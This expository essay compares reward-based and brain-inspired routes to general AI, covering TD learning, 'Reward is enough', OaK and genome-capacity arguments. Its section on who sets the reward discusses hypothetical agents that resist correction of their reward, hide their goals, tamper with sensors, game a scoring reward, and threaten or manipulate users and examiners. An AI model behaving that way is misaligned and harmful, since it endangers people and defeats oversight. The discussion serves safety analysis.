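# Two routes to artificial general intelligence: learning from the brain and learning from reward

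## Learning from reward: the ideas and terms needed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can achieve a wide variety of goals in varied circumstances, at about human level or above. Two claims have shaped much of the debate about how to build one. The first is that research should be guided by biological brains. The second is that reinforcement learning (RL) could be enough when combined with deep networks. RL is learning by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. Deep networks are artificial neural networks with many layers, whose connection weights change in training.

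In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) argue for learning from the brain on the grounds that it is the only existing proof that intelligence of this kind is possible. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known case for learning from reward, conjecturing that powerful RL agents "could constitute a solution to artificial general intelligence".

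The two views are compatible. Animals learn from reward, and the early designers of RL methods took ideas from research on animal learning, so anyone who copies the brain will probably copy some RL. Hassabis and colleagues add that finding a known algorithm at work in the brain strongly supports including it in a general AI system.

Built-in structure is knowledge or constraints present before learning starts. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a gazelle calf that struggles to its feet minutes after birth and runs at 20 miles per hour half an hour later. Half an hour of trial and error from a blank start could hardly produce that. Hassabis and colleagues also point out that the brain is modular, with distinct subsystems for memory, language and cognitive control, and that it does not learn by one global principle of optimisation.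 If this inherited organisation is essential to intelligence, reward and a large uniform network will not be enough.

Silver and colleagues accept part of this. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions, so some knowledge must be innate. But they argue that the agent's capacity limits how much innate knowledge it can hold, and that useful prior knowledge is hard to construct. Hassabis and colleagues, for their part, treat biological plausibility as a guide but ultimately judge by what works, and they don't want engineers to copy neurons one by one. So the dispute is largely about how much has to be in place before learning begins, and whether human designers have to put it there.

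### The problem an agent faces

RL divides the world into an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. Silver and colleagues count even a robot's own body as part of the environment. In their example of a kitchen robot, the agent receives an observation at each time step, such as a camera image, and responds with an action, such as a command to the motors of an arm. The environment then changes, partly because of that action, and supplies the next observation along with a reward, a single number that measures progress towards the goal. For this robot, the reward might reflect how clean the kitchen is, as judged by a person who inspects it occasionally.

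The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks its next action from what it has observed. The policy is written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. RL researchers call s the "state", and Sutton and Barto advise readers to think of it as whatever information the agent has about its environment. One observation may not give the agent enough information. For example, an image of a door could match many places in a building, so a robot needs some memory of how it got there to identify the door it is facing.

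Reward specifies what the agent should achieve, not how to achieve it. Sutton and Barto warn against using reward to teach a method, because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and still lose the game. Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is the separate claim that a sum of rewards can express every goal. Silver and colleagues distinguish this from their own claim about intelligence.

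A good action now may pay off only much later. In Go, the usual reward is 0 after every move until the last, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The agent therefore aims at the return, the total of all future rewards, usually with a discount on distant ones:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

Here t is the present time step, rₜ₊₁ is the next reward, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 the agent gives more weight to later rewards. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in a task that never ends. For example, an unending stream of rewards of 1 adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. In an overview also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99. A delay of 15 steps shrinks a reward of 1 to 0.86 and a delay of 17 steps shrinks it to 0.84, which gives the agent a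 mild incentive to hurry. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds.

The RL problem is to find a policy that maximizes the expected return in an environment whose workings the agent does not know at the start.

### Estimating value one step at a time

Because reward can come so late, most RL methods have the agent learn a value function, an estimate V(s) of the total future reward to expect from situation s if the agent keeps following its policy. Suppose every stroke in golf earns a reward of −1. A ball one stroke from the hole then has a value of −1, and a ball two strokes away has a value of −2. Reward is the same for every shot, but a player can choose between shots by comparing the values of the places where the ball would land.

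The obvious way to learn values is to wait until the end, add up the rewards, and correct the estimates. Temporal-difference (TD) learning avoids the wait. After each step from situation s to a new situation s′, with reward r along the way, the agent makes this update:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The expression in square brackets is the TD error, the gap between what the agent predicted at s and the better-informed prediction it can make one step later. The step size α (alpha) is the fraction of that gap to correct.

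Suppose an animal or a program sees a cue followed by a drop of juice worth 1, and let α = 0.5 and γ = 1. The estimate for the cue starts at 0. The trial ends with the juice, so no later reward is expected and V(s′) = 0. On the first trial, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and adding half of it raises the estimate to 0.5. On the second trial, half the reward is already expected, so the error is only 0.5. On the fourth trial in this table, the experimenter withholds the juice.

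| Trial | Estimate when the cue appears | Reward | Error when the juice is due | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

The error on the last trial is negative because the agent expected juice and received none. After many more rewarded trials, the estimate would have reached 1, the error when the juice arrived would have reached 0, and withholding the juice would have produced an error of −1.

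If the cue comes at unpredictable moments, the situation just before it keeps a value near 0, so the cue's appearance also produces an error. This error equals the cue's current value, which is 0 on the first trial, then 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Over repeated trials, the error moves from the juice to the earliest reliable sign of juice. Neuroscientists have recorded much the same pattern in neurons that release the chemical dopamine, which is a large part of why the two claims about AGI are so closely related.

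Once the cue is worth 1, a tone that always precedes it will gain value too, because the step from tone to cue brings no juice but has an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. Psychologists knew this effect in animals as second-order conditioning, and Hassabis and colleagues describe it as particularly relevant to the origin of TD methods. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program was another precursor. Sutton named and analysed TD learning in 1988.

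TD learning updates each estimate using another estimate. Even so, for a fixed policy with a separate table entry for each situation, mathematicians have proved that the estimates converge to the true values if the step size shrinks suitably over time. With a constant step size α, they keep fluctuating with recent outcomes. TD learning is also often faster than waiting for the final outcome. Sutton and Barto tested both methods on a row of five positions, where a walker starts in the middle, steps left or right at random, and earns 1 only by leaving at the right-hand end. Averaged over 100 runs, the TD estimates were consistently closer to the true values. There is no general proof that TD learns faster, and their textbook treats the question as open.

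An agent cannot choose actions from the values of situations alone, because it also has to know where each action leads. A common solution is to learn a value Q(s, a) for each action in each situation and pick the action with the highest value. Q-learning does this with a TD update of the same form. The actor–critic method instead keeps an explicit policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic), and uses the critic's TD error to adjust both. An action becomes more likely after a positive error and less likely after a negative one. With either method, the agent must sometimes try actions that do not look best, or it will never discover better ones. The simplest scheme is to pick a random action on a small fixed fraction of steps.

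### What a deep network adds

A table works for five positions but not for camera images, because the robot will almost never see exactly the same image twice, and a table holds no useful estimate for an entry the agent has never visited. The agent can instead compute the value from the observation using a function with adjustable weights, so that what it learns in one situation changes its estimates for similar ones.

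Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a row of 1,000 positions cut into ten blocks of 100, where each block shares a single estimate. Experience at one position now changes the estimate for its 99 neighbours, visited or not. After 100,000 episodes the estimates were close to the best that ten numbers could do, but they formed a staircase, flat within each block, where the true values rise almost in a straight line. Someone had to choose the blocks by hand. A deep network learns for itself which situations to treat alike, and this is what researchers mean by "deep RL". The TD error does the same job as before, except that it now adjusts the weights w:

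w ← w + α[r + γV(s′, w) − V(s, w)]∇V(s, w)

The last factor, the gradient, gives how much a slight change in each weight would change the estimate for s, so the weights that most influence the estimate change the most. Hassabis and colleagues describe how the deep Q-network, or DQN, used a closely related method to reach expert play on Atari video games with only the pixels of the screen as input.

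The convergence proofs for tables do not carry over to deep networks. A deep network's estimates may not converge to the best available ones, and with some methods they diverge, growing without limit. The sufficiency claim for deep RL is therefore a conjecture about how such systems behave in practice.

### Reward, labels and prediction

RL is one of three broad ways to train a network, and much of the later argument depends on what each can supply. For example, a network might have to deal with dirty plates. In supervised learning, people label photographs of plates "clean" or "dirty", and training reduces the mismatch between the network's answers and these labels. In learning by prediction (also called self-supervised learning), nobody writes labels, because the data contain the answers. The network sees part of a recording and has to predict the rest, as a language model predicts the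 next word of a text. In RL, a robot does something to the plate and receives a number, the reward.

From that number alone, the agent cannot tell what the right action would have been, or which of several hundred arm movements deserves the credit. For this reason *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) presents RL as a weaker form of supervised learning. Sutton and Barto class it as a separate kind of learning, partly because only an RL agent needs to explore, since its own actions determine what data it will see.

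Learning from reward has the advantage that nobody needs to know the right answer in advance. Labels are only as good as the person who writes them, and on unfamiliar problems, where learning would help most, there may be nobody who knows the answers. Learning by prediction needs no teacher and can use enormous amounts of data, but it doesn't give a network a goal, so something else has to determine what the network should do with its predictions.

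### Learning with and without a model

The methods described so far are model-free, meaning the agent learns from the consequences of its actions without learning to predict those consequences. A model-based agent also learns a world model, an internal model that predicts the next situation and reward for a given action, and uses it to plan. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), like Sutton and Barto, describes the model as the only optional component of an RL system.

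If someone blocks a corridor in a maze the agent knows well, a model-free agent has to walk into the obstruction, perhaps many times, before the lower values spread back to the earlier turnings. A model-based agent can update its model after meeting the blockage once and plan a new route before taking another step. Models can therefore improve sample efficiency, meaning the learner needs less experience to reach a given level of performance. Murphy notes that model-free methods can need many interactions with the environment, which matters when those interactions are expensive. But a model can be wrong, and small errors compound when the agent plans many steps ahead.

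Many systems mix the approaches. Sutton's Dyna, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as an influential early model-based design, learns from both real steps and steps simulated by its own model. The distinction between the approaches is separate from the one between the two claims about AGI. An advocate of reward can accept world models so long as the agent learns them as a means to reward, whereas others hold that prediction should come first and reward should play a small part.

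### Pretraining

Pretraining means training a network to predict a large body of data before training it on reward. Most of today's language models start this way. Their data are mostly human text, and the pretrained network can already continue a sentence, a computer program or a mathematical argument. Engineers then use it as the starting policy for RL, with reward for, say, a correct final answer.

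Pretraining comes before RL because reward would otherwise be too rare. A network with random weights will almost never write a correct proof, so a reward for correct proofs would give it nothing to learn from. A pretrained network sometimes succeeds, and RL can make those successes more frequent. Pretraining thus gives a machine a head start, somewhat as evolution did for the gazelle, but it draws on the recorded work of people.

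This makes it harder to judge whether reward is sufficient, since a success by such a system is evidence for the combination. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* (2026), Silver regards language models as fundamentally limited because they build on human knowledge, and he wants to do without it. He founded a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, to develop systems that learn mainly by trial and error. By September 2026 investors valued the company at $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*), and it planned to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs.

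## The argument that maximising reward is enough

Silver's bet on trial and error goes back to "Reward is enough", a 2021 paper that he wrote with Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton when all four worked at DeepMind. The paper makes two claims, and a reader can accept the first but doubt the second. The first, a hypothesis to explain intelligence, is that the many abilities that make it up all serve the pursuit of reward. The second, a conjecture about how to build it, is that a strong enough RL agent in a rich enough environment will in practice become generally intelligent.

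### One goal, many abilities

AI researchers have usually studied each ability as a separate problem. They split language into tasks such as parsing and tagging parts of speech, treated vision as segmenting and recognising objects, and used game-theoretic equilibria to describe social behaviour. Silver and colleagues suggest that a single objective could underlie all of these abilities. In their formal statement, intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as" serving an agent's pursuit of reward.

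"Reward is enough" starts from John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and it represents a goal as a cumulative reward. It then argues that the natural world is so complicated that an agent cannot collect much reward in it without perceiving, remembering, planning and dealing with other agents. The behaviour that earns the most reward must therefore show those abilities, even though none of them was specified separately.

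The first example is a squirrel whose only reward is satiation. To keep hunger down, it has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them on branches and in snow, choose where to hide them and remember the places. It also has to bluff other squirrels so that they don't steal its store. Similarly, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would need to recognise a dirty fork through glare and clutter, know where the forks are, and follow conversation well enough to predict the next mess. It would also benefit from persuading young children to make less mess.

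Silver and colleagues think reward maximisation explains more than treating each ability as a separate problem does. A researcher who studies vision as classification can describe how an animal tells a crocodile from a log, but reward explains why the animal needs to. Starting from reward also removes the problem of combining separate abilities, which was a difficulty for older Go programs that used different methods for openings, tactics and endgames.

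Silver and colleagues argue that abilities appear as by-products of pursuing some ordinary goal, and that the choice of goal may matter little. They reject a trivial reading of the hypothesis, in which a designer produces almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly, for example with a reward for each grammatical sentence, and then says that grammar serves reward. In their example, an agent earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. At first it only has to recognise pebbles and pick them up. To collect far more, it would have to learn how tides move pebbles, use vehicles, get people to help, quarry stone and shape new pebbles, and perhaps build a corporation to do it all. In a world this complicated, a silly reward would call for much the same abilities as a sensible one.

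### From explanation to a machine

The hypothesis covers any agent that maximises reward well, however it works, including a squirrel that relies on instinct and a robot that follows hand-written rules. The conjecture adds a method, learning by trial and error.

Silver and colleagues defend that choice by arguing that no agent has room for the knowledge that all its possible lives would require, so it has to learn what its own life requires. An early human, for example, might have been born in the Arctic or in Africa, among polar bears or lions, and might later have farmed, gone to war or lost their sight. Silver and colleagues then argue that an agent that can keep adjusting its behaviour to increase its total reward must eventually develop any ability that its environment repeatedly requires.

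"Reward is enough" does not present its argument as a proof. It offers no guarantee of sample efficiency, acknowledges that someone could construct environments in which learning fails, and predicts that the speed of progress will depend on the environment, the algorithm and its built-in biases. Its evidence is a few successes, including AlphaZero in Go and chess, and a robot arm that learned to separate objects and adjust its hold on them when rewarded only for successful grips. It describes all of these settings as far narrower than the world that animals face.

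An agent that maximises reward does not have to learn from the reward number alone, though the title of Silver and colleagues' paper may suggest otherwise. In their discussion section, they respond to the worry that one number per step is too little to learn from. They answer that the agent can also learn from its own value estimates, from predictions of what it will observe, and from watching other agents.

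### Why they reject the alternatives

Silver and colleagues argue that neither prediction nor finding patterns in unlabelled data is enough by itself for goal-directed intelligence, because neither gives an agent a goal. They object similarly to the free-energy principle, Karl Friston's proposal that brains work to minimise surprise. They say a system built on it might acquire several natural abilities, but its designers could not direct it at an arbitrary goal such as checkmate.

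A system that learns actions by imitating enough human examples might be expected to develop every human ability. "Reward is enough" argues that such a system still could not be expected to pursue non-human goals in non-human environments, and that it may stay within what people already do. The paper finds the same limit in any fixed set of recordings. For example, a large collection of data on squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. A learner that can act can instead find out which gaps in its knowledge matter now and fill them.

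Silver and colleagues treat evolution, which produced every natural intelligence, as an example of reward maximisation rather than a rival explanation. Reproductive success is one possible reward, and mutation and crossover are one way of maximising it. Engineers can choose a different reward and a different method.

These arguments are about what each alternative could do alone, so they don't apply to a system that learns mostly by prediction and imitation and then receives some reward, which is roughly how companies now build language models. The case against recorded data also depends on whose records they are, because people, unlike squirrels, have left many plans for machines such as nut harvesters.

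### Weaker and stronger versions of the claim

Sutton had already defended a weaker claim in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which reviewed computer chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. In each field, he wrote, researchers who built in human knowledge did well for a while and then lost to general methods that could use more computation. He named two such methods, search and learning, and learning can be from labels or text as well as from reward. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* counts every neural network, including large language models, as an example of the lesson. So someone can accept Sutton's whole argument without taking a position on whether reward is enough.

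"Reward is enough" (2021) is stronger because it commits to a single objective. But it allows an agent's knowledge to come from different sources. Designers may build some in, and the agent may learn more from teachers and libraries in its environment.

Four years later, Silver and Sutton (2025) argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human data was close to its limit as a source of progress in mathematics, coding and science, and that agents learning mainly from their own experience would soon take over. They thought that today's technology, with suitable algorithms, was already a good enough foundation for this. Their leading example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with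 a proof checker.

Silver and Sutton want agents to have a continuing stream of experience. A language model typically answers a question and carries little over to the next conversation. The health assistant they describe would follow someone's sleep and exercise for months, and could take steps that have no immediate benefit but help later.

Silver and Sutton also want grounded rewards, which measure what happened in the world. An expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, and companies often obtain rewards for language models this way. A grounded reward would come from someone who ate the cake and reported whether it was tasty. Silver and Sutton think that judging in advance limits how good the agent can become, because it gets no reward for a good idea that the judge fails to appreciate.

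An assistant trained on one fixed reward would still serve users poorly, because they want different things. Silver and Sutton propose using a neural network as the reward function. It takes the agent's interactions with the user and the world as input and outputs a single number. If the user asks to get fitter, the number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might depend on exam results. A higher-level process adjusts the network according to the user's satisfaction, while the agent maximises the current reward. Silver and Sutton still mention the argument that a single simple reward might produce broad ability, but in their proposal the choice of reward, which hardly mattered for the pebble collector, needs its own learning system.

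Two new companies make the strongest versions of the argument. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, explain why the venture capital firm Sequoia invested in Silver's company. It is building what Silver calls a "superlearner", meant to discover all knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, without pretraining or imitation. That rules out even the hundred thousand human proofs that AlphaProof began with. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* gives Silver's aim as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge".

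Ineffable has so far released information mostly about its money and staff. Kahn reports a seed round of $1.1 billion, the largest in Europe, and six senior hires. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new RL algorithms and will run the company's RL work. The company does not appear to have published a research paper or a test result, so outsiders cannot yet judge the method.

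Oak Lab, also new in 2026, is after an agent that never stops learning. Behind it is a design that Sutton outlined in a 2025 talk, *The OaK Architecture*. The name stands for options and knowledge. An option, in RL, is a way of behaving that lasts for many steps, such as walking to a door, together with a rule for when to stop. An OaK agent would go through the same cycle for as long as it runs:

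1. It constructs a new feature of its experience, for example the sound of a bell.
2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature occur.
3. It learns an option that achieves the subtask.
4. It learns a model of where the option leads.
5. It plans with that model.

The agent builds new features and options from those that prove useful, so nobody has to design its abstractions in advance. It also tunes a separate step size for each weight as it learns. Sutton presented this as an outline. It depends on deep networks that keep learning reliably for as long as they run, which he acknowledged researchers did not yet have. Results from a complete OaK agent do not appear to be public.

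### Would a learner find the best behaviour?

All these versions of the argument except *The Bitter Lesson* need a step from "the best behaviour would use this ability" to "a learner will acquire this ability". The pebble collector example shows how much can go wrong in that step.

Suppose it can gather 10 pebbles a day by hand, for ever. Alternatively, it can spend 1,000 days building a quarry, collecting nothing in the meantime, and then make 1,000 pebbles a day. With a discount factor of γ per day, the two plans are worth:

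By hand: 10 / (1 − γ)

Quarry: γ¹⁰⁰⁰ × 1,000 / (1 − γ)

The quarry is the better plan only if γ¹⁰⁰⁰ is more than 0.01, which requires a γ above about 0.9954. At γ = 0.99, gathering by hand is worth about 230 times as much as the quarry, so the best behaviour involves no engineering. At γ = 0.999, the quarry is worth about 37 times as much as gathering by hand. Whether maximising the reward requires intelligence can therefore depend on the designer's choice of γ.

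For the far-sighted agent, building the quarry is best. Suppose that takes 20 decisions in a row with ten choices each time, only one sequence works, and no step along the way earns a pebble. Random trial and error would find that sequence about once in 10²⁰ attempts, or roughly once every three million years at a million attempts a second. Gradual improvement doesn't help either, because an agent with half a quarry collects fewer pebbles than one that never started.

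Silver and colleagues start from an agent that can keep improving its reward, but in a case like this, improving the reward is the hard part. The extra signals in their discussion section would shorten the search. An agent with a good model of how rock breaks could work out how to quarry before trying it, and an agent that watched people quarrying could copy them. But success would then depend on having a good model or people nearby who already know how to quarry, and a large eventual reward guarantees neither.

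The squirrel raises a similar difficulty. A nut harvester would do a lot for a squirrel's hunger, but no squirrel has built one. One reasonable reply is that squirrels have small brains, and Silver and colleagues do define the agent as limited in capacity. But then the result depends on what the agent starts with as well as on the reward and the environment, and what the agent must start with is what they dispute with people who want to start from the brain. *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) makes a related point about reproductive success. Measured by biomass, plants are the most successful organisms on Earth, with bacteria a distant second, so an organism can do very well by that measure without any intelligence.

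It is hard to say what would refute the hypothesis. Its phrase "can be understood as" describes a way of looking at behaviour, and Silver and colleagues accept that for any behaviour someone can devise a reward that would induce it. They exclude rewards designed to fit a particular behaviour, but they set no standard for how rich an environment has to be. The conjecture has a similar gap. One clear success would confirm it, but repeated failures wouldn't strictly refute it, because anyone could blame them on an agent that wasn't powerful enough.

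Some narrower claims can be tested. If the choice of reward matters little, agents trained on quite different simple rewards in the same rich world should develop overlapping abilities. Ineffable's version is easier still to test, because it specifically leaves out pretraining. Comparing its learner with a pretrained agent that cost as much to train would show how much ability is lost without pretraining.

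### Vagueness and behaviourism

Herbert Roitblat (2021), in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, called the 2021 claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless". He argues that it is circular because Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure the achievement of goals by reward, and then explain intelligence as the result of maximising reward. Roitblat compares this to the student in Molière's play who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing virtue.

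The criticism that the general statement is circular is fair. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and reward measures how well an agent achieves them, saying that intelligence serves reward adds little. But there is also a more specific claim, that an agent maximising a reward not defined in terms of language or memory would develop both in a rich enough world. That claim could be false, so it isn't circular.

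Roitblat's stronger objection is that reward can only select among behaviours that something else has produced. A mouse thrown into a cave doesn't learn to fly and use sonar, however useful these would be. In machines, he says, the designers supply the available actions. He gives the example of AlphaZero, whose designers provided the rules, a way of representing the board, a list of possible moves and a method for searching through them. It never had to discover that it was playing a game, or that players take turns. Roitblat argues that a general intelligence would have to formulate its own representations of a problem, which RL cannot do because it only selects.

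The mouse is not quite a fair example, because Silver and colleagues count the body as part of the environment and ask only that the agent do well with the body it has. A fixed list of actions is also less limiting than it sounds, since a robot that can only send commands to its motors can combine them into movements that no designer listed. The point about representations is harder to answer, and the 2021 paper does not resolve it. OaK, in which the agent creates its own features and subtasks, is a direct attempt to answer it.

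Both critics trace the argument to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained behaviour, including language, by an organism's history of reinforcement. Roitblat recalls Noam Chomsky's severe 1959 attack on Skinner's account of language. Silver and colleagues anticipate the comparison and argue that RL, unlike behaviourism, allows an agent to construct and use internal state. Glukhov answers that even the most radical behaviourists never denied internal states. Skinner thought them secondary to an organism's genes and history. Otherwise, Glukhov says, the two theories match term by term: stimuli correspond to states, responses to actions, and reinforcement and punishment to reward.

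Glukhov seems to be right about Skinner. He is also right that the hypothesis explains behaviour as Skinner did, from the environment and the reward, and leaves open what goes on inside the agent. The likeness ends when someone has to build the agent, because Skinner could treat what goes on inside an organism as a by-product, but an engineer has to design a value function or a world model, and the agent won't work if the design is bad.

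Glukhov also doubts that reward can account for invention. He argues that an optimising agent might learn to repeat a message to get it through noise, but could never invent block codes, which attach a short summary to each block of data so that the receiver can repair errors. Evidence now counts against this as a claim about machines in general. Silver and Sutton point to AlphaZero's new strategies in chess and Go, and The Algorithmic Bridge notes that GPT-6 can handle Millennium Prize problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics. But GPT-6 learned from human text, so it doesn't show what reward alone would achieve.

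### Who sets the reward

Even if maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence, it could be a dangerous way to do so. Glukhov points out that the kitchen robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including utensils, pets, children and their parents. He thinks a person has to build in the rule against killing beforehand, because it is absurd to expect a robot to learn it by trial and error.

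If almost any reward leads to intelligence, becoming intelligent will not by itself give an agent better goals. The pebble collector would still care about pebbles, and Silver and colleagues expect it to need skills that include persuading people and building a corporation.

In their 2025 paper, Silver and Sutton concede that people will have fewer chances to step in when agents act by themselves for long periods, and that agents which do not think in human terms may be harder to interpret. But they expect an adjustable reward function to help. In Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, a machine turns the whole Earth into paperclips. With an adjustable reward, they say, signs of human concern would change the machine's goal before it went that far, though they add that perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

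Steven Byrnes, who works full time on making such agents safe, agrees with them that powerful AI will come from RL. In his reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that their plan for controlling it would fail. An agent whose reward depends on a fitness tracker could earn more by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker or threatening to kill the user unless they exercise. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe or threaten the examiner.

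In Byrnes's view, adding the user's feedback does not remove the problem, because the agent can also obtain that feedback by force or manipulation. He pictures the adjustable reward function as 100 weights on signals such as body mass index, company profits and "likes". If every setting of those weights gives a capable agent some dangerous incentive, a clever method of adjusting them does not make the agent safe.

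Byrnes also expects today's way of fixing bad rewards to stop working once agents plan well enough to foresee the correction. Engineers now switch the agent off, change the reward and try again. In one racing game, an agent learned to score points by driving its boat in circles while on fire, and its designers could simply edit the reward. A person who thinks the cafeteria may be closed brings a packed lunch, and an agent that thinks its programmers may change its goal would also prepare, perhaps by hiding that goal.

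An agent might resist a change in its reward because it chooses plans using its learned value function, which can differ from the reward itself. Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses an addictive drug because their present values count against taking it, even though it would be rewarding. Some people with an addiction take medicine that makes the drug less rewarding, which amounts to editing their own reward function. This is admirable in a person, but similar behaviour in a machine would make the effect of any reward hard to predict.

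Byrnes explains why everyday experience is a poor guide to how an agent that learns only from reward and experience would behave. Most people are kind partly because they have innate social drives, and today's language models inherit much of their behaviour from human writing. Such an agent would have neither. On this view, Ineffable's plan to do without human data would also remove something that makes current systems fairly safe. Byrnes says that copying the part of the human reward system that produces kindness might help, but that nobody yet knows how it works.

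Byrnes argues from examples and reasoning about incentives, without experiments, and his case concerns agents much better at planning than any that existed when he wrote. He also thinks that a safe reward function probably exists. Still, Silver and Sutton's proposal doesn't resolve the problem of timing, because people can correct a reward step by step only while the agent doesn't prevent them. Byrnes considers rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. This would weaken the agent's motive to resist correction, but it would also give up the long-term planning that streams of experience were supposed to make possible.

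## The argument that the brain should guide the design

Silver and colleagues do not settle what an agent has to start with, which is the main question for researchers who begin from the brain. Some of the answers these researchers give would barely change an RL researcher's plans, while others imply that a single simple reward could not be enough.

### One working example

Hassabis and colleagues begin by arguing that there is a vast number of possible designs for a generally intelligent machine, and they expect very few to work. Trying designs more or less blindly would then be hopeless, so any hint about where to look is very useful. The human brain provides such a hint because it is a solution that people can examine.

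Hassabis and colleagues expect the brain to suggest methods that engineers have not thought of and to show which existing methods deserve more work. If an algorithm performs poorly in machines but turns out to be central to how the brain functions, they would put more engineering effort into it and expect that effort to succeed.

A lack of evidence from the brain is a much poorer reason to drop a method. Backpropagation is the standard algorithm for working out how much each weight in a deep network contributed to an error. It seemed to require every forward connection to have a backward partner of exactly equal strength, which mammalian brains do not have, so many researchers thought the brain could not use it. Engineers adopted it anyway, and deep learning depends on it. Hassabis and colleagues describe work from about thirty years later in which backward connections with fixed random strengths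 were good enough for learning, so the brain may do something similar after all.

To decide what to copy from the brain, Hassabis and colleagues use a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that understanding a complex biological system requires explanations at three levels. The computational level is the system's goal, the algorithmic level is the procedure that achieves it, and the implementation level is the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. In TD learning, for example, the goal is to predict future reward, and the algorithm is the update that uses the TD error. An animal implements this update by changing its synapses, and a machine does so with arithmetic on a chip.

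Hassabis and colleagues want to copy the brain's goals and algorithms and mostly ignore how neurons implement them. An algorithm that runs on neurons can also run on silicon, and leaving out the biological detail lets engineers use whatever a chip does well. By contrast, the Blue Brain Project set out to reproduce neural circuits closely, and neuromorphic engineers build chips that work like neurons.

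Copying algorithms assumes that neuroscientists can find them. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this assumption on something people already understand completely, a processor chip from early home computers and games consoles. They simulated the chip running video games such as Donkey Kong and studied it with standard neuroscience methods. For example, they disabled transistors one at a time to see which games stopped working, much as researchers learn from brain injuries. The methods found many patterns but produced nothing like an engineer's account of how the chip processes information. Some transistors were essential to only one game, but it would be a mistake to conclude that their function was to run that game.

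The test counts most against collecting data and hoping that an explanation will emerge. Samuel Gershman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, called neuroscience's contribution to AI "a little bit oversold" in a podcast debate, Brain Inspired's *BI 095 Chris Summerfield and Sam Gershman* (2021). He argued that researchers who gather data without a theory learn little that an engineer can use, while those who already have a theory of the computation could build it into a machine without looking at the brain.

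Christopher Summerfield, who co-wrote the 2017 paper with three others, did not disagree. He replied that neuroscience mainly offers AI mature tools and approaches, such as skill in framing a research question, rather than theories of how the brain works. That is much less than the paper promised. But Gershman's dilemma leaves out a case that the paper covers, in which an engineer has ten plausible theories and only enough money to build one. Evidence from the brain can help the engineer choose if the theories make different predictions that someone can measure.

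### How much a genome can specify

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from a clever learning algorithm. He compares children with an image system trained on more than 10 million labelled examples, a number a child could reach only by asking a question about every three seconds, day and night, for a year. Many AI researchers conclude that children must be very good at learning from unlabelled experience. Zador doubts that such learning could explain how a colt walks within hours of birth or why a spider is born ready to hunt.

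Deer mice are his best example because the evidence separates the effects of inheritance from those of upbringing. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

However, the genome cannot hold a wiring diagram of the brain. It has about 3 billion letters, each carrying two bits because there are four possible letters. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least a thousand synapses each, and specifying which neuron a synapse connects to takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits.

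Genome: 3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits

Wiring diagram: 10¹¹ × 10³ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The human brain's wiring diagram is about 600,000 times too large to fit in the genome, even if every letter of the genome described wiring. (Zador puts the gap at "at least six orders of magnitude", which is slightly more than his figures give.) Under the more conservative assumption of one bit per synapse, which *Lost in translation* uses to estimate how much human brains can have in common, the diagram is still about 17,000 times too large. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so its whole diagram would take up roughly 7 kilobytes and could fit in its genome.

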